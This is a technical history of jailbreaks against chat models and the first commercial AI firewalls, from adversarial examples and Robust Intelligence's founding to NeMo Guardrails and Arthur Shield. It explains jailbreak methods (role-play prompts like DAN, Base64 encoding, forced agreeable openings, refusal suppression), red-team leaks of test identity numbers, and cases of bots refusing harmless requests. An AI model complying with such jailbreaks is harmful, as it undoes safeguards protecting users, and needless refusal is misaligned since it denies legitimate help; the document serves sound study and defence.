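# Automated jailbreaks and the first commercial AI firewalls: a technical history

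## What a jailbreak is, what an AI firewall does, and how both are measured

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. An AI firewall is a product outside the model that inspects inputs and outputs while the model runs, and may block or alter them. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media after OpenAI released ChatGPT. From 2023, researchers published algorithms that search for jailbreaks automatically, and companies began selling firewalls for language models. Attackers and sellers both report their results as percentages, which are easy to misread.

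### How a model learns to refuse, and why the lesson can fail

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, and the model then computes new probabilities from the prompt plus everything written so far. The probability of a whole response y is therefore the product, over all positions t, of P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}). Because each pick is random, the same prompt can produce different responses. A setting called the temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are picked.

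This procedure does not check whether a request is acceptable. Developers later train the model to refuse some requests by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences between answers become a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The model generates refusals the same way it generates other text, and training has made them more probable.

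Safety training may also act mainly on the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers forced its replies to begin with a short apology. When they instead supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models that had almost never answered harmfully did so more than half the time.

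Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. Human demonstrators do not write refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with an apology is seldom penalised for what it would have written otherwise. Training on examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal often made models more robust. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes that the weakness arises because the later tokens of a refusal are so predictable from the earlier ones that the model learns little from them. If so, the weakness is not confined to the opening of a response.

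*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers a different explanation, based on the request, and proposes two ways that safety training fails. In "competing objectives", a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly conflict with its training to be safe. In "mismatched generalization", the request takes a form that the model can understand but that its safety training never covered. GPT-4, for example, could read requests in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, and answered some that it would have refused in plain English. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on over 96% of the harmful prompts tested, including all 32 that the researchers drew from the developers' safety testing.

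Those models are long out of date. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, and report that modern models often resist plain harmful requests better than their predecessors but are still vulnerable to automated attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because the combination is further from anything in the safety training.

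### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. The attacker does not have to be the user. In an example from SC Media, a shopper asks for a summary of product reviews, and the model follows an instruction hidden in one of them. The answer may contain nothing that the developer trained the model to refuse.

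The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. His definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires an application to have joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Industry usage is looser. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, applies the term to any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, which includes most jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy. The distinction matters when reading test results because a filter may do well on one kind of attack and badly on the other.

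### One request through a firewall

Suppose a customer types a question into a bank's support chatbot. Before the question reaches the model, the firewall runs an input check. This may be a list of forbidden patterns, a small classifier, or a guard model, which is a separate model trained to label prompts or responses as allowed or not allowed. The check typically produces a score, which the firewall compares with a threshold the operator has set. The firewall then blocks the message, alters it (by masking an account number, for example), or passes it on.

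If the message passes, the model generates a response, and an output check scans it before the customer sees it, with the same three possible outcomes. Many applications also fetch documents for the model to use. Rik Turner, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer*, describes a further check on this retrieved material, which may contain injected instructions.

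AI firewalls are named after older products with a simpler task. A network firewall filters traffic by port number and protocol, and a web application firewall checks the content of messages for signs of malicious code. An AI firewall has to interpret ordinary language.

The input check can stop an attack before the model has written anything, but it has to predict from the prompt what the model would do. The output check examines the answer itself. However, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that output-based detectors also tend to flag toxic responses that no jailbreak caused. Each check adds delay and cost.

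A firewall is easier to change than safety training built into a model's weights. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet and colleagues point out, whereas developers can update a separate detector with new examples every week. A company can also put a firewall in front of a model whose weights it does not control. But a firewall protects only the traffic that passes through it, while safety training is present wherever the weights are used. Anyone who holds the weights can still remove that safety training with further training. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% with six small updates on 100 harmful examples.

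Firewalls have two further weaknesses that follow from their position. First, Wei and colleagues argued that a safety mechanism must be as sophisticated as the model it guards, because otherwise an attacker can write a request that the model can interpret but the filter can't. Meeting that requirement would sacrifice part of a filter's appeal, which is that it is smaller and faster than the model. Second, Turner said that many current products judge each prompt on its own, so they may miss an attack that unfolds over a conversation. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 1,364 adversarial conversations in which the attacker sent about three prompts on average. In such conversations, the harmful purpose may become explicit only near the end.

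### What an attack success rate counts

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. An attacker can also search for a prompt on a model whose weights are public and then try it on a closed one. An attack transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. A universal jailbreak is one that works on most forbidden requests. Developers run many of the same attacks on their own models to find weaknesses before others do, a practice known as algorithmic red teaming.

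The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden answer within a stated number of tries. Because a large test produces more responses than people can comfortably read, researchers often use a judge model, a language model that classifies each response as a successful jailbreak or not.

Changing any part of that definition can change the score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. An attack that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89%, and an attack that uses gradient search scored 31%. The first score was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second was based on a single response. With 392 tries, a request that has a 1% chance of success per response will succeed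 at least once 98% of the time. The two scores measured different things, so they could not show which attack was better.

The attack success rate also depends on the choice of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known set of 160 "harmful" prompts included harmless ones, such as a question about using dating apps. Of the ten prompts under political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbade, seven were borderline, and two clearly broke no rule. When a model answers a harmless prompt, the answer still raises the attack success rate.

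Then there are the judge's own mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a test reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it miscounts as successes. Take a true rate of 50% and a judge that recognises 90% of the successes but miscounts 30% of the failures. The test reports 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues set this beside a second system, also with a true rate of 50%, on which the judge errs in a different pattern and the test reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, and yet one looks much safer than the other.

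The most important distinction in testing a defence is whether the attack was tailored to it. In a static attack, testers replay a fixed set of prompts that were not designed for that defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the prompts against the particular defence under test. A static test is useful for checking whether a filter recognises existing attacks, but it gives little evidence of how the filter would perform against someone who can see a prompt refused and try something else.

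Even without such an opponent, filters miss more jailbreaks over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on the months that followed, assuming that attackers did not adapt to it. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels kept that share low because these jailbreaks, all written by people, changed gradually.

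### False alarms when attacks are rare

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly blocks. When attacks are rare, even a 1% rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, a filter that catches 95% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate will flag 95 attacks. It will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of the requests it flags will be attacks.

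Better detection would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct, because a filter that caught all 100 attacks would add only five true alarms and remove no false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same argument to software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He assumed 20 suspicious records in a million and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what share of alarms would be real. Even if the software caught every break-in, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at one in 1,000. He expected security staff would soon learn to ignore such a system. An AI firewall that blocks automatically doesn't wait for staff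 to act on its alarms, so its false alarms block legitimate customers.

The problem is hard to see in test sets because attacks are common in them. One set in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, has 432 inputs with injections and 585 without. On that set, the filter in the example would raise about 410 true alarms and 6 false ones, and would look nearly perfect. The study therefore reports how many attacks each detector catches when its false-positive rate is held at 1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also treats overall accuracy as insufficient for a filter that must allow or block inputs.

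The measured false-positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs are tested. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that some detectors with high overall scores rated harmless text as almost certainly an injection, apparently because it used computer-security vocabulary. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) measured false-positive rates on 1,000 ordinary Enron emails, ranging from zero for a text classifier to 5.7% for a detector that uses a model's internal activity. Its designers had aimed for about 5%, which is tolerable in a research contest. In the service described above, a 5% rate would wrongly block about 50,000 requests.

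### A hundred tries

An attacker's chance of success grows with repeated tries. If each try has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The chance passes 50% at 35 tries. In general, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries, each with chance p, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Real tries are not independent in this way, because requests differ in difficulty. If 2 requests in 100 succeed every time and the other 98 never do, the average is still 2% per try, but after 100 tries the attacker has the same 2 answers as after one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in jailbreak data on 159 harmful prompts. Each prompt on its own followed the formula, but the chance per try varied so widely between prompts that the average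 success rate against most models climbed more slowly than the formula would predict from a single average. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that requests that are difficult on one model tend to be difficult on others, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models how the chance of success also varies between wordings of the same request.

The defence also makes attempts depend on one another. A filter with fixed rules returns the same result for the same text every time, so sending an identical message a hundred times is no more likely to get past it than sending it once. An operator who notices the first ten attempts may also close the account. By contrast, an attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed as he continues, so a formula with a fixed p doesn't describe his chance of success.

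## 2013 to 2022: adversarial examples and a firewall for predictive models

Before anyone automated jailbreaks of chatbots, researchers had spent about a decade fooling image classifiers. Yaron Singer and Kojin Oshiba, who worked on the same weakness at Harvard, founded Robust Intelligence in 2019 and sold a product called the AI Firewall. It protected predictive models, which output a score or category, such as a fraud risk, rather than free text.

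### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and outputs a label such as "panda". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made a network mislabel pictures by changing them so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes it as an input x̃ that the network gets wrong even though its distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a natural input x is very small.

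Szegedy and colleagues found these changes by maximising the network's prediction error. Ordinary training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, whereas this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. Their optimisation was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much cheaper method, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the altered input in one step:

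x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the error of a model with weights θ on an input x whose correct label is y. The gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the direction to move each input number to raise the error. The method keeps only that direction and moves every number by the same small amount, ε.

A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5. If each input moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.16. If each input moves by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 5. Goodfellow and his co-authors pointed out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, although people often blamed the problem on deep networks.

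Szegedy and colleagues reported that a picture altered to fool one network could also fool a second network trained on different data. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described a single change that caused errors on most natural images and carried over to other networks. An attacker could compute it once and add it to any picture. Jailbreak researchers later adopted both ideas, along with the words "transfer" and "universal".

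### Why defences failed against a new attack

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. In 2014 Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote that no model had yet resisted adversarial examples while keeping the best accuracy on ordinary inputs. A model trained on examples altered by one method may also still fail on examples altered by another.

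*Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other chooses a type of change. If the first player commits to a classifier trained on one type, the second can cause errors again by picking another. Testing only with the original attack would miss this weakness. The same pattern appears in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which reports substantial gains in robustness when the attack used in testing matches the kind used in training.

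Sarkar and colleagues, who include Singer and Oshiba, tried to prepare a classifier for several attacks at once. They wanted the classifier h with the smallest error on whichever type of change i hurt it most, or

min_h max_i L_i(h).

The algorithm began with equal weight on unaltered data and each of five types of change. After each round, it put more weight on the types with the highest error. Worst-case accuracy rose from 50% to 70% on attacks that were also used in training. The mathematical guarantee covers only the listed types.

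Singer also worked on a defence in which a system holds several classifiers and uses one at a time, so the attacker can't know which one to fool (Harvard Magazine, *AI and adversarial attacks*, 2019). This helps if the classifiers make different mistakes, but Szegedy and colleagues had found that separately trained networks often make the same ones. An attacker who knows of the defence can also look for a change to the input that fools the whole set.

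### From loan grades to a company

Oshiba took Singer's graduate seminar as an undergraduate, according to Warner in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a company history published by Sequoia, the investment firm that backed them. The 2018 paper, which they wrote with two other Harvard researchers, shows the kind of weakness they thought businesses should worry about. It used 421,095 loan applications to LendingClub, an online lender that gave each applicant a grade from A to G. Moving to the next grade could change the interest rate by 2 to 5 percentage points.

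The researchers trained a neural network to predict the grade, and it was right 94.46% of the time. Changes averaging 1.3% per feature then made it misclassify 95% of inputs. One simpler attack needed no gradients. It altered only the ratio of the loan to the applicant's income, and an applicant could make much the same change by rounding a figure on the form.

The network was a stand-in, however, because the researchers had no access to LendingClub's own model. Some of the attacks also changed all 44 numerical features, including a credit score that applicants do not supply themselves. The researchers call for more work on which features people could realistically change.

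Robust Intelligence continued to publish attacks. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, studied images made only of black and white pixels. Small changes of shade are impossible there, since a pixel either flips or stays as it is. (Anyone attacking text has a similar problem, because there is no such thing as a slightly different word.) Their algorithm, SCAR, is a black-box attack that sees the classifier's confidence scores. For an image x′ with correct label y, it calculates the gain from flipping pixel p as

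F(x′)_y − F(x′ + e_p)_y,

where F(·)_y is the confidence in the correct label and e_p stands for the flip. It flips a pixel with a large gain and repeats until the label changes or it has used up its allowance of flips. To make the damage less visible, it considers only pixels on the border between black and white areas. It also saves queries by first trying the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that recently showed a large gain.

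Flipping a single pixel was often enough to make Tesseract, a popular open-source text reader, mistake one English word for another. The researchers also report fooling cheque-reading software that they licensed from companies that supply most major US banks. The software compares the amount in figures with the amount in words, and the attack made it read the same wrong sum in both. They tested licensed copies, so the result does not show that a forged cheque would have passed a bank's other controls.

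### What the firewall did

Singer wanted to protect the customer's model externally, without changing it. In *Eliminate AI failures*, a Practical AI podcast episode recorded around the end of 2021, he said that retraining an image classifier to resist adversarial inputs would cut its accuracy from 98% to 37%, and that no company would accept such a loss. He added that software engineers don't expect to write their own antivirus programs.

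The engineering argument is sensible, but the accuracy figure supports it less than he suggested. He recalled the figure as a result for images, then presented it as a mathematical fact about robust training. On LendingClub data, *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* found that its higher-capacity models lost no material accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The product first tested the customer's model. In a podcast from Databricks, a data-software company, Singer listed inputs his company used, including one-pixel changes, images of the wrong size and records with a missing feature. The tests measured how each fault changed the model's predictions, and the results were used to train the firewall. The firewall, which Singer said took one line of code to install, sat between the incoming data and the model. It scored each record on how likely it was to fool the model, and could raise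 an alert or correct the record.

Many companies already checked data before it reached a model. Singer said such checks could convert a number stored as text but would miss an absurd value, such as an age of one million, because they included no information about which values were normal. He also wanted the firewall to distinguish mistakes that would change a prediction from those that wouldn't, to avoid needless alarms.

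In Globes' *Robust Intelligence to expand Israel activities after raising $30m*, Singer described a client whose fraud models went wrong when the field for a transfer's country of origin contained "us" instead of "US". The data came from several systems and its format had changed, so the failure did not involve an attack.

Suppose a fraud model has a separate yes-or-no input for every country code in its training data. "US" switches on the input for the United States, but "us" matches no input, so the model scores the transfer as if it had no country. During testing, the firewall could change only the capitalization of the country codes in sample records and measure how much the fraud scores moved. If they moved a lot, the firewall would treat the field as sensitive. When a live record arrived with "us", it could flag the unfamiliar value and replace it before the model produced a score.

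Choosing the replacement is harder than detecting the fault. In Singer's example, an age field contained the birth year 1985, which the firewall might replace with the most common age in the data. The prediction would then be plausible for a typical customer, but the real customer may be very different. In the fraud model, the same rule would change "us" to "US" if most transfers came from the United States, but it would also change "de" to "US". The model would then score a German transfer as an American one, and nothing in the record would show the mistake.

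Checks against normal values can also miss errors that fall within the normal range. In Calcalist's *The man who's restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, Singer said that air fares should fall between about $100 and $2,000, so the software would flag a price quoted in yen. A range check would not flag a $300 fare entered as $800. The loan attack of 2018 needed changes of only 1.3% per feature, which would usually stay within a normal range too. Singer's likelihood score was meant to cover more than range errors, but Robust Intelligence gave neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate for the firewall when it announced its December 2021 funding.

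Some installations could not stop a bad input. Singer described a lighter version that read stored logs of inputs and predictions, so it found problems only after the model had made its prediction. SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) says only that the firewall itself notified software teams, while Calcalist's *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global* (2021) says it corrected data in real time.

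### A mock-up, one customer or ten

Warner's account of the early sales is frank for an investor's publication. In late 2019, Singer offered JP Morgan Chase a pilot that exposed weaknesses in its predictive models, but the bank turned him down after one of its engineers saw no current need for such a product. The first sale came in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, after a cold approach on LinkedIn. Robust Intelligence had no working product, so it showed Expedia a mock-up made in the design program Figma. Its engineers hoped to build the product while the contract was being negotiated.

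Expedia's vice-president of data science valued the product for quality assurance, perhaps more than for security. His organisation had many researchers with doctorates but little coding expertise, and he hoped the software would find faults in their models, which predicted, among other things, whether a customer would buy a ticket or book a room.

The following month, Global Venturing reported that Robust Intelligence had raised $14 million and had 10 clients and 15 staff; StartupIntros (2020) dates the announcement to 21 October. In Warner's version, however, the company had one customer a year and a half after it started, and seven of its twelve employees left in discouragement three months before the product was due. Perhaps the ten clients included companies on unpaid trials. Companies have reason to count clients generously when they announce funding, and a low point improves a story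 about a founder's persistence, so neither number is very reliable.

By December 2021, Globes was reporting that Robust Intelligence had 50 developers and dozens of paying customers, including PayPal, Expedia and the insurer Tokio Marine. The company had just raised another $30 million in a round led by the investment firm Tiger Global. Calcalist's interview with Singer put sales in the tens of millions of dollars, which is surprising if Warner is right that the company had been down to five employees earlier that year. JP Morgan Chase later became a customer too, before January 2023 by Warner's account. Fast Company's *This company's software is designed to protect against AI disasters* also lists the bank among the firm's new clients, with Deloitte and Hitachi.

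The public description of the product changed over the same period. Global Venturing's report on the 2020 funding described tools to prevent malicious attacks on companies' models. The company's December 2021 announcement led with accidental errors, and its main example was the fraud model that mishandled capital letters. Although the founders took their subject from research on attacks, customers had reason to buy the product because of ordinary bad data.

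That announcement also used the name "AI Firewall", almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Warner, writing several years later, applies the name to the Expedia sale too. Singer told Calcalist that nobody else was making such products, though others had already thought of the idea. *Systems and methods for securing machine learning models* (Ganesan, Pandian and colleagues, 2022), a US patent that NTT DATA Services applied for in December 2019, describes intercepting data before it reaches a machine-learning model.

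Automated jailbreaks of chat models therefore cannot have prompted the original AI Firewall. Singer did mention a chatbot when he explained the risks to Practical AI, but it was an earlier Microsoft system that learned from Twitter. People had made it produce racial slurs by corrupting its training data with abusive messages, which is not a jailbreak.

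## 2023: firewalls for language models and the rival claims to be first

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 disrupted the business of protecting AI models. Within about two months, Robust Intelligence's customers had paused their purchases because they no longer wanted to spend money on predictive models. In early May 2023, people were still writing jailbreaks by hand. By then, the chipmaker NVIDIA had released free software for controlling chatbots, and Arthur, a New York company that monitors AI models, had announced "the first firewall for large language models".

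### Jailbreaks from a website

ChatGPT's users found the early jailbreaks by rewording refused requests, and they shared what worked. Many told the model to play a character without rules. The best-known prompt of this kind, DAN, gave detailed instructions for the role and required answers to begin in a fixed way. Other users wrote requests in a cipher, broke up the sensitive words or switched languages. Alex Albert collected such prompts on a website, Jailbreak Chat, which ranked them by votes.

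Developers updated their models, and users looked for new wordings. Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe a cat-and-mouse game between the two, although they call the attacks prompt injections.

Wei and colleagues point out that an adversarial example, such as an altered picture that fools an image classifier, makes a model err, while a jailbreak gets it to use an ability it already has. A jailbreak is also usually readable, and the same wording can often carry many different requests, so someone who knew nothing about machine learning could copy one from a website and insert their own request.

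Wei and colleagues tested four prompts that ranked highly on Jailbreak Chat in April 2023. With the most effective, a role-play prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 97% of 32 harmful requests and the newer GPT-4 answered 75%. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none and refused every role-play attack. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, but the model also refused a harmless request in the same wording. Other kinds of attack still worked on it.

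### Testing why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. To test the effect of competing objectives, they wrote an attack that asks the model to begin its reply with eager agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal would then be an unusual way to continue. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 requests. When the researchers replaced the eager opening with a plain greeting, it answered 6%, close to the 3% it answered with no attack.

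Another attack forbade the model to use common words of refusal. It succeeded on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules. There were only 32 requests, so the two attacks got seven or eight answers, and the versions used for comparison got two or none. These results support the explanation, but the sample is too small to measure the effect precisely.

The researchers doubted that larger models would remove the conflict, because it is part of what training optimises. They cite InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose training maximised a quantity of roughly this form:

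E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answering prompt x with y, and π is the model in training. The KL term penalizes moving away from π₀, the model before this stage. The last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text z, and β and γ are weights.

Suppose training should make the model refuse a certain prompt half the time, and each response counts as either a refusal or an answer. If π₀ already refused that prompt 10% of the time, the unweighted KL penalty is about 0.5. If π₀ refused it once in 10,000 times, the penalty is about 3.9. It is therefore harder to teach the model to refuse a prompt that π₀ rarely refused.

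The clearest evidence for mismatched generalization came from comparing two models. When the researchers encoded harmful requests in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered fewer mostly because it could not understand the requests, and the researchers marked 91% of its replies as unclear. GPT-4's greater capability therefore made it easier to attack in this way.

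The study's perfect score on the 32 requests comes from counting a request as answered if any of 28 attacks worked on it. A single attack that combined several methods succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks, it succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their models' training data, so the evidence for these causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called this explanation a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for the failures were insufficiently understood.

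Wei and colleagues had also begun to automate parts of their attacks. In one, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words in a request so that they could be disguised. The attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of requests to Claude. The researchers expected an arms race in which models would help defeat their own safety training, but they left the automatic discovery of jailbreaks as an open question.

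### Six weeks for a prototype

In January 2023, Singer was expecting a seven-figure contract from a consulting company. According to Warner, the company's managing director of AI phoned to say that the chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where language models had dominated the conversation, and now doubted that Robust Intelligence's products were relevant. Other customers had stopped buying too. They would not pay to protect predictive models and did not yet know what they would build instead.

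Singer proposed that Oshiba lead two engineers and build a working firewall for language models within six weeks. They would then release a new version every six weeks, each with more tests and protections. Within six months, the whole company was working on protecting language models.

Warner reports the plan but not whether the team met its first deadline. If it did, the prototype existed by about the middle of March. On 4 May, Robust Intelligence's *New Capabilities to Stay Ahead of AI Risk* (2023) advertised tests for generative models but did not mention a firewall for them. By the end of that month, the company was offering demonstrations of its AI Firewall to businesses worried about chatbots.

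The new product's first paying customer was a Fortune 100 company that Singer met at a Cisco conference. The company signed up for a pilot, which exposed serious weaknesses in its system, and then extended the contract. Warner does not say when the sale took place.

### NeMo Guardrails and a competitor's tests

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that developers use to write rules for a chatbot, on 25 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). In NVIDIA's announcement, *Right on Track*, Cohen described topical rules that keep a bot on its subject, safety rules against false or offensive statements, and security rules that limit which outside applications it may connect to. He also called the toolkit the product of several years' research, so the work must have started before ChatGPT came out.

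NVIDIA explained the mechanism in a technical post. The developer writes sample messages for each kind of request, such as several ways of saying hello. When a user sends a message, the software finds the most similar samples, and a language model uses them to produce a short standard paraphrase. The software then matches the paraphrase to a rule, chooses the next action and generates the reply.

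Suppose a phone company wants its bot to avoid politics. The language model might paraphrase "Who should I vote for?" as "ask about politics", and the matching rule would make the bot decline. But if the model paraphrases a message wrongly, the software may apply the wrong rule.

Robust Intelligence soon tested version 0.1.0 using NVIDIA's example bot, which was supposed to answer questions only about a US jobs report. Robust Intelligence's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023) describes how testers started with health care, which the jobs report mentions, and gradually led the bot to the Franco-Prussian War and the plots of the Back to the Future films. The bot behaved differently after each restart, and at the end of one chat it refused a legitimate question about the jobs report. Even off topic, it answered only factual questions. The test showed that the bot could be led off topic, which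 is a less serious failure than giving dangerous help.

For Robust Intelligence's second *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* post (2023), testers gave a bot details of 50 invented phone plans and turned on a fact-checking rule. The bot answered three questions almost correctly, then offered a "plan 55" that did not exist. The rule let the answer through. NVIDIA told the testers that a language model has trouble verifying many facts in one query.

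The testers also connected a bot to invented employee records containing a stand-in for Social Security numbers. NeMo Guardrails had no rule for detecting personal data, so the testers wrote their own. The first version searched replies for the name of the data field, the second searched for numbers in the right format, and the last asked a language model to inspect each reply. They defeated every version by getting the bot to disguise the information or release part of it.

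This experiment provides little evidence about NVIDIA's own rules. The testers acknowledged that their checks might not be the best the toolkit could offer. The Financial Times article *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023) reported the leak without that caveat, and Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* later described the episode as a discovery of vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's guardrails.

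Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in the result. It advised clients to avoid NVIDIA's software and ended both posts by offering a demonstration of its own firewall. It also published examples but no success rates. NVIDIA had already warned that its sample rules were not ready-made safety features, and it fixed one cause of the problems. Cohen told the Financial Times that the software was a "starting point" and that NVIDIA had received no other reports of misbehaviour.

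The testers mainly recommended that companies keep private data away from chatbots. They argued that neither guardrails nor a firewall such as their own can reliably stop a determined user from extracting it.

### Arthur Shield and its successors

Arthur, like Robust Intelligence, had built its business on predictive models. It announced Arthur Shield on 4 May 2023, nine days after NVIDIA's release. Adam Wenchel, its chief executive, told VentureBeat that guardrails such as NVIDIA's were aimed more at developers, while Shield would help organisations prevent real attacks. Shield's filters checked both the prompts sent to a language model and its responses.

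Wenchel said Arthur used language models to evaluate the output of other language models because more sophisticated systems need more sophisticated monitoring. Wei and colleagues made a similar argument two months later. Arthur published no detection rate or false-positive rate with the launch.

In September, the Toronto company Armilla AI announced AutoGuard as "the first truly intelligent firewall" for generative AI. A customer would describe in ordinary language how a model should behave. According to Armilla AI (2023), AutoGuard then generated its own examples, looked for weak spots in its guard model and trained that model further. A week later, Robust Intelligence (2023) offered its firewall for use with software from the database company MongoDB.

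The sellers described their products as follows.

| Product | What the seller said it checked | Availability at the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, 25 April 2023 | Off-topic conversation, false statements, toxic text, attempts to obtain inappropriate answers, unsafe connections to other software | Free download, with warnings about production use |
| Arthur Shield, 4 May 2023 | Leaks of sensitive data, toxic text, false statements, malicious prompts (including attempts to bypass safety controls), prompt injection | Beta version for selected customers |
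| Armilla AutoGuard, 28 September 2023 | Leaks of private or confidential data, false statements, gender and racial bias, jailbreaks | In use by selected clients |
| Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall with MongoDB, 5 October 2023 | Prompt injection, extraction of personal data, false statements, "many other risks" | Customers could sign up for access |

More companies followed in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare announces new defensive AI products for protecting LLMs* (2024) reported in March that Cloudflare, which runs networks and protects websites, was developing a Firewall for AI. Securiti (2024) announced a "new category of LLM Firewalls" in April, a year after Arthur's launch. In May, Nightfall AI released a product also called Firewall for AI. SiliconANGLE's *Nightfall AI introduces ‘Firewall for AI’ to enhance security* (2024) described it as protection against data exposure and prompt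 injection.

### Who was first

If the claim to be first covers firewalls for any AI model, not just language models, Robust Intelligence was years ahead of Arthur. The company's blog, *The AI Security blog*, lists a post from August 2021 with "The AI Firewall" in its title. Cisco, which bought the company in 2024, credits it with the "industry's first AI Firewall", and that claim is most convincing in this broader sense.

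It is less clear when Robust Intelligence finished that original product, which Expedia had bought based on a mock-up. In December 2021, Jewish Business News' *Robust Intelligence raises 30 million for AI firewall* (2021) still reported that the company "is building" it, though the company may have meant it was improving a product already in use.

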